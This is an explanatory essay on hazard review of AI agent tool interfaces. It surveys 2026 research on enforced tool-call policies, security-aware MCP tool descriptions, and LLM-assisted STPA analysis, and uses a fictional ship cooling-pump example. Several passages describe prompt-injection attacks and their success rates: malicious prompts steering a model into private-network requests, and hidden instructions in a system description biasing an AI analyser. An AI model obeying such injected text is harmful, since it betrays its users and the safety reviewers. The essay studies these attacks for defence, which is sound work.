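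There is a good model for the missing experiment. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply three methods of analysis to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and traffic collision avoidance. They found that STPA covered a wider variety of software safety requirements than fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis, but took inexperienced analysts longer. A study of tool entries would keep the method the same and vary the documents:

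| Documents | What reviewers receive |
|---|---|
| Original entries | The tool entries as their developers published them |
| Expanded entries | The same entries, with every fact from the ICD added as ordinary text |
| ICD | A full interface control document |

The expanded entries separate the effect of content from that of format. If reviewers did badly with the original entries but equally well with the expanded entries and the ICD, the problem would be missing information, which developers could add. If they still did worse with the expanded entries than with the ICD, the ICD's layout would also be helping, perhaps because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

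Before the experiment, a separate team with access to the code and equipment would list the known hazards for each system. Some hazards should lie in a single tool, such as a missing speed limit, and others in the routes between tools, such as an old repair note that causes a pump to stop. Fuller entries might help reviewers find the first kind but not the second. All reviewers would apply the same 13 guide words and record "hazard", "no hazard" or "unknown" for each prompt.

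The main result would be the share of known hazards that each reviewer found. The researchers should also record false alarms, time taken and, above all, how often a reviewer wrote "no hazard" where there was one. People who don't know which documents each reviewer had would match the answers to the list of known hazards, counting repeated descriptions of the same hazard only once.

One reviewer for each set of documents wouldn't be enough. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) acknowledges that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different sets of hazards. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests measuring this variation by having several analysts work independently and comparing their results.

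The number of reviewers depends on how much they vary. A common rule for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation between reviewers and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If reviewers typically varied by 20 percentage points and the researchers wanted to detect a difference of 20 points, they would need 16 people per group, or 48 in all. To detect a difference of 10 points, they would need 192. They could manage with fewer if each reviewer analyzed three systems, with a different type of document for each. No reviewer should see the same system twice, because someone who has read the ICD can't forget what was in it.

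Language models could also act as reviewers, at far lower cost and with hundreds of repeats. The results would apply only to those models and would soon be out of date, so the researchers would still need human reviewers for comparison. It would also help to let some reviewers run the tools, since Hasan and colleagues could find certain limits only by running them.

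## Proposals for tool interfaces that support hazard review

Nobody has yet compared how well reviewers find hazards with different kinds of interface document, but researchers have begun to propose better tool interfaces. In 2026, one team designed labels and rules that software would enforce on every tool call, and another rewrote tool descriptions to warn the model about dangerous uses. A safety reviewer can rely on a limit that software enforces once someone has tested it, but with a written warning the reviewer also has to find out whether the model follows it. US law has pushed defense programs to put part of their interface documents into machine-readable formats.

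### From a hazard to a rule on tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) begins with STPA, the method that works back from losses to unsafe commands. Its example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a person's calendar using three tools: list_events reads the calendar, update_event changes an event, and send_email sends a message.

Suppose the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when he already has a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails Bob about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody has attacked the system, and all three tools have worked correctly.

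To look for such hazards in advance, developers first list the people the agent affects, here the user and the others at the meeting. They write down what each group values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value hearing about changes promptly, so another loss is a late notice. The developers then ask how the agent could cause each loss, and decide which losses matter enough to need a requirement.

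This leads to two requirements. An email about a change must contain only the essential details of the event, unless the user authorizes more. The agent must also promptly notify everyone else attending. Software can't check for "essential" or "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into stricter rules:

- Event details are private from anyone not attending the event, and so is anything derived from them. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
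- After every call to update_event, the agent must immediately call send_email once for each attendee.

The first rule limits where data can flow, and the second sets the order of calls. A developer would enforce them through four kinds of policy:

| Policy | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a flow | Private details can't go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
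| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking the user | The first email to each attendee goes out automatically |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

A program outside the agent would intercept each call and apply the policies, so they would hold even if the model did not follow its instructions. The user would have to confirm only calls that could lead to a loss, because people who see too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

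The intercepting program needs information on which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. MCP's annotations are optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues would require every server to provide at least three labels: what the tool can do (such as read, write or execute), how confidential its data is, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a request for confirmation.

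Labels could make the undocumented routes between tools much easier to review. A model with 50 tools has 2,450 such routes, but if labels sort data into four kinds (private or public, verified or untrusted) and tools into four capabilities, a reviewer has only 16 combinations to consider. However, software would then treat every route in a combination alike. On the ship, the radar's temperature and the month-old repair note could both count as public and verified, though only the temperature should affect the pump. The three labels also don't cover units or timing.

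### What Doshi and colleagues tested

The team tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, which comes with a program that searches for rule violations. Their model included the tools, the steps an agent could take, and a label on each message. Without the policies, the search quickly found a sequence that put private data into an outside email. With them, it found no violations, and safe sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing everyone.

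The search covered every sequence up to a fixed length, which is more thorough than testing a sample. But it did not involve a language model, and the data in the Alloy model already had labels. In a real system, the language model writes the text of an email, and software has to determine how private that text is. If the software treats everything the language model writes after reading a private event as private, it will block the email to Bob that the mustlist requires.

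The most cautious policy in the paper has the same problem. It bans all emails once the agent has called list_events, so an agent that lists the events, finds the conflict and moves the meeting can't send the email it then needs to send. Doshi and colleagues also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid this problem if the software could tell which events were unrelated.

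The program that would intercept real calls and the trials with real tools are still only planned. The trials would measure how many risky interactions the policies cover and how often users must confirm something. Doshi and colleagues limit the proposal to agents with one narrow task because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. They say it may be right to give an agent very little autonomy in safety-critical settings, or not to use one. The ship's pump might fall outside the uses they have in mind.

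### Warnings written for the model

A method called SPELLSMITH relies on the tool description instead. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 43 of the 53, untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. (This paper is separate from the survey by Shi, Zhang and colleagues that compared descriptions with code.)

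One tool is described as "Convert a webpage to markdown", and its schema accepts any text as the address. Its server checked only that the address wasn't empty, so an attacker could lead a model to request a page from the server's private network. The developers added a check on the address, but a user later pointed out that attackers could still bypass it. Repairs like this took 37 days on average and changed about 204 lines of code.

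SPELLSMITH leaves the server's code alone. It first uses the tool's name, description and schema to build a risk profile:

R = ⟨C, P, W⟩

C is the tool's high-risk capabilities, P is the parameters that could carry an attacker's input, and W is the types of vulnerability that might result. For the webpage tool, C could be network access, P the address, and W requests to private pages. SPELLSMITH then adds the profile to the tool's description, along with instructions about which calls to refuse. Before each call, it prompts the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments are dangerous.

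A risk profile contains some of what a hazard analyst would put in a worksheet, since it connects a parameter to something that could go wrong. But SPELLSMITH builds the profile without checking the code, so it can't confirm that the danger is real. It could also miss a danger that the original entry doesn't hint at.

The team tried 792 malicious prompts on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

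| Description given to the model | Without the request to reconsider | With the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning added | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Wrong vulnerability named | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SPELLSMITH's risk profile added | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Asking the model to reconsider prevented most of the attacks without any change to the description. A description that named the wrong vulnerability worked almost as well as one that named the right one, and better than a general warning, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious rather than from accurate information. This second result matters more to a safety reviewer, because a false description could improve the model's behavior and still send the reviewer looking for the wrong hazard.

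All the test prompts were malicious, so the results don't show how often SPELLSMITH would lead a model to refuse a legitimate call. On the ship, the radar could overheat if the model refused to speed up the pump. The text also doesn't enforce anything, so an attack that gets past the model still reaches the vulnerable server.

Shi and colleagues also counted the optional fields in 1,856 tools from 100 servers. Only 13 percent had an output schema and 18 percent had annotations. Seven percent of the descriptions included security restrictions or guidance against misuse. If a protocol required the labels that Doshi and colleagues propose, most developers would be writing this kind of information for the first time.

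### When a language model does the hazard analysis

STPA takes a lot of work, so a safety team with hundreds of tool entries might use a language model to analyze them. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to programs that do this, including one they had built.

In their program, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a blank entry for each way that each command could be unsafe, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a type of unsafe command, but it can still leave a controller or command out of the control structure.

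When the program analyzed itself, it identified hazards such as an unrecorded change of model and tampering with the description of the system under study (not an MCP tool description). An instruction hidden in that description could cause the model to ignore part of the system or treat a serious hazard as minor. The team found this hazard by reasoning about the program. It also tested the program on 20 adversarial requests, some of which hid instructions in the system description. Adding 21 written rules for the analysis raised the average safety score across all the requests from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, but the paper gives no separate success rate for hidden instructions.

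The same hazard would apply to an analysis of tool entries, because the developer of each tool writes the text that the model analyzes. If the pump's description included "certified safe at all speeds", the model might not look for hazards at high speed. Tetteh and colleagues recommend treating such text as untrusted data, checking where it came from and whether anyone has altered it, and reporting any instructions it contains.

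They also tested how much the results depended on the model and the document. When four models analyzed the same description of the program, they produced between 48 and 248 unsafe commands. In another test, the team wrote shorter and longer descriptions with the same components:

| Length of description | Unsafe commands | Safety themes found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 66 words | 60 | 4 |
| 227 words | 48 | 3 |
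| 490 words | 80 | 8 |

This is some of the closest evidence to the missing experiment on tool entries. The shortest description didn't mention the part that compares answers from different models, and the analysis missed the related theme. With the longest description, the analysis covered all eight themes. But the middle one did slightly worse than the shortest, so extra detail didn't always help. The team found the themes by searching for keywords, which gives a longer analysis more chances to match. No safety engineers scored the results, so it isn't clear which models or descriptions helped identify more real hazards.

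### Machine-readable interfaces in defense programs

US defense law also splits an interface definition into data for computers and explanations for people. Since 2019, major new weapons programs have had to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable, which means building systems from parts that the military can add, remove or replace. Congress extended the rule to other defense programs in 2021.

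Under 10 U.S.C. 4401, as published in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, interfaces between parts must either follow widely supported standards, if suitable ones exist, or come with three items from the contractor. These are a machine-readable definition of how values validly pass from one part to another, a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing standards, and documentation that explains what the interface's elements mean. A format is machine-readable if a computer can easily process it without human intervention.

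An interface's definition corresponds to the schema in a tool entry, and its documentation corresponds to the description. A defense contractor that has to deliver both can't omit the documentation, whereas MCP makes the description optional.

A related provision from 2021 requires each program to keep a record very close to an N-squared matrix. The program must list its modular systems, the information that should pass between them (such as tracks and commands), and the purpose of each exchange. It must also give a default configuration that specifies which systems should communicate. A reviewer could compare that configuration with the connections in the real system. The developer of an MCP server can't provide an equivalent record, because each user decides which other tools to connect.

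The military services must store the interface definitions in repositories. DLA's *Modular System Interface (MSI) Repositories* links to the Air Force, Army and Navy repositories, where a safety team can look for another program's interfaces, though most of the material requires an account.

In December 2025, Congress removed a separate instruction to use consensus-based standards for major interfaces as far as possible. According to PolicyRisk's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*, the services must now ensure that the interfaces are "adequately designated and defined" and come with the documents other companies need to connect their parts. The machine-readable items remain in the law. Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* lists only one change to that section from the 2025 act, to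 a cross-reference.

The military services are also acting on the approach. In July 2026, the Air Force published two open architecture standards, one for mission systems and one for autonomy (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). In September, the Army secretary ordered programs to use modular, standards-based interfaces (Edwards, 2026, *Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces*).

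The law's stated goals are competition, innovation, easier upgrades and systems that work together. The items it requires don't have to specify how old data can be, what happens after a fault, or which values affect safety. Practice may also fall short of the law, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) found that the Defense Department doesn't consistently coordinate these design decisions across weapons programs. The defense rules are therefore good evidence that software can read part of an interface document, but they do little to show that such a document is enough for a hazard analysis.

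### The pump's entry, rewritten

The original set_pump_speed entry gave only a name, a short description and a number. A fuller version could look like this, with fictional limits:

```json
{
  "name": "set_pump_speed",
  "description": "Sets the radar cooling pump's target speed in revolutions per minute (rpm). Open the water valve first. The pump can take 20 seconds to reach a new speed. A status of 'changing' means it has not reached it yet.",
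  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "speed_rpm": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 600,
        "maximum": 3000,
        "multipleOf": 10
      }
    },
    "required": ["speed_rpm"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": {"enum": ["changing", "at_target", "fault"]},
      "measured_rpm": {"type": "number"},
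      "measured_at": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
    },
    "required": ["status", "measured_rpm", "measured_at"]
  },
  "_meta": {
    "ship.example/interface": {
      "version": "2.0",
      "rateLimit": "One decrease every 30 seconds; increases at any time",
      "preconditions": [
        "Valve sensor reads open",
        "For a decrease: radar below 45 C, reading under 10 seconds old"
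      ],
      "faultResponse": "Pump runs at 2400 rpm after 60 seconds without contact",
      "authority": "Cooling model and duty engineer; only the engineer can stop the pump, at its own panel"
    }
  }
}
```

With the range, a team can answer several guide words that it previously had to mark "unknown", such as "more" and "reverse", but the range can't exclude every wrong unit. For example, if the manual recommends a flow of 2,000 liters per hour and the model sends 2000, the server will accept it as a speed.

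The rate limit applies only to decreases, because a limit on increases could delay cooling when the radar is getting hot. It still prevents the model from switching rapidly between high and low speeds, since every cycle includes a decrease.

The next table separates what software can enforce from what the model has to understand.

| Addition | What software can enforce | What remains a statement for the model |
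|---|---|---|
| Units | Nothing directly, though the range catches some errors | The number means revolutions per minute |
| Range | The server refuses speeds outside 600 to 3,000 | Which permitted speed suits the conditions |
| Rate limit | The server refuses a second decrease within 30 seconds | When to try again |
| Preconditions | The server checks the valve and temperature sensors | The valve has to be opened first |
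| Fault response | The pump's controller changes to 2,400 after a minute without contact | What to tell the officer about the fault |
| Authority | The server checks the caller's credentials | Whether the officer's request justifies a change |
| Version | The client refuses an entry that differs from the approved copy | What has changed since the last version |

MCP ordinarily requires servers to validate inputs, which covers the range but none of the other additions. For those, someone has to write the checks in the server, client or pump controller. Writing "valve sensor reads open" in the entry doesn't connect the sensor. A reviewer would need to see the code and a test of each check, because software can fail to follow a correct interface document, as happened with Mars Climate Orbiter.

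The fuller entry reveals a hazard that the original could not. If someone closes the water valve and the pump then loses contact with the server, the controller will wait a minute and then run the pump at 2,400 revolutions per minute without water, which could damage the pump. A reviewer can find this hazard by comparing the fault response with the preconditions. The engineers could fix it by connecting the valve sensor to the pump's controller as well as the server.

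The sensor checks also add flows to the N-squared matrix that don't pass through the model, and these can fail in new ways. If the valve sensor wrongly reads "closed", the server will reject every change, including an increase during an attack.

Most of the safety information is in the metadata because many clients pass only the name, description and input schema to the model. With such a client, a reviewer can correct the fault response without changing the model's input, so there is no need to retest the model's behavior.

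The new entry at least partly fills 12 of the 16 fields from the Navy's form for an interface requirements specification, up from two. It still omits the accuracy of the measured speed, the pump's modes, its safety criticality and a method of verification. It also has no second signature. The owners of the pump and of the model would have to agree on the approved copy before the client could check against it.

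### The case for enforced entries

People who think such an entry can serve as an interface document can argue that a reviewer doesn't need to predict which speeds the model will request. The server accepts 241 speeds, from 600 to 3,000 in steps of ten, and the reviewer can assume that the model might request any of them at any permitted time. If no sequence of permitted calls can burst the hose or overheat the radar, the way the model chooses a speed doesn't affect those hazards.

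Doshi and colleagues' Alloy search checks every possible sequence of tool calls up to a limit instead of predicting which one the agent will choose. If enforcement were outside the agent, the analysis would also apply to a model that was confused, badly trained or under an attacker's control.

Supporters can also point out that interface documents have never described everything inside the equipment. Lalli and colleagues recommend leaving internal workings out of an ICD. Defense standards treat a person as a component with inputs and outputs, and no document specifies exactly how an officer will think. Engineers manage this uncertainty with limits, interlocks and confirmations, which they can also put between a model and its tools. On this view, rejecting a tool entry for omitting the model's reasoning would hold it to a stricter standard than an ICD.

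### The case against them

Skeptics can reply that an ICD can leave out the fire-control computer's internal behavior only because a separate requirements document covers it, and that a language model has no such document.

They can also argue that few commands are always safe. A pump speed of 1,000 might be enough in harbor but too low during an attack. The server can reject that command when the radar is hot, but only if someone anticipated the condition and installed a sensor. As engineers add more conditions, control of the pump shifts from the model to the server's code.

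Enforcement is also better at stopping calls than at supplying missing ones. A mustlist can require an email after a calendar change because the change triggers the rule. But if the radar starts to overheat and the model does nothing, the server has no call to check. The engineers would need a thermostat that speeds up the pump without a call from the model.

Free text is even harder to check. The ship's model can also call send_message, whose main parameter is text. A schema can limit the message's length and recipients, but can't check whether "the radar is cooling normally" is true. An officer who believed a false message might leave the radar on until it failed. The hazard would come from how the model described the temperature, even though every call complied with its entry. Doshi and colleagues make the related point that the risks of agents come less from single tool calls than from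 how tools, data and context combine.

Skeptics also question the comparison with people. An officer trains for years and usually behaves consistently from day to day, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and a new description for one tool can change how the model uses another.

The case for enforced entries is strongest for tools like the pump, where sensors can measure the dangerous conditions and ordinary code can respond to them. The skeptics' objections apply most strongly to tools that send messages, run shell commands or take other inputs that can mean almost anything.

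### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of these proposals should reconsider if mishaps or near misses keep happening even though every call complies with its approved entry and every check works. A single case might only mean that an entry lacks a precondition. But if new cases kept appearing after engineers had fixed the earlier ones, it would mean that reviewers were missing hazards when they relied on the entries and checks alone.

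Adding one more group of reviewers to the proposed experiment on documents could provide evidence sooner. These reviewers would receive the fuller entries, the code for the checks, and records of how the model had used the tools. If they found many more of the known hazards than reviewers who had only the entries and code, supporters would have to accept that the model's behavior was an important part of the interface.

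Skeptics should reconsider if a hazard list stays complete when the model changes. To test this, reviewers would write the list from the entries and the checks, without knowing which model the ship would use. Testers would then connect several models, including some released after the review, to a simulated ship and try to cause a mishap. If every mishap came from a hazard already on the list, the reviewers would not have needed a specification of the model.

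The strength of this evidence would depend on the number of trials. If testers ran n independent trials and found no unlisted hazard, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such hazards was below 3/n, or one in a thousand for 3,000 trials. This bound would apply only to missions and attacks like the ones they had tried.
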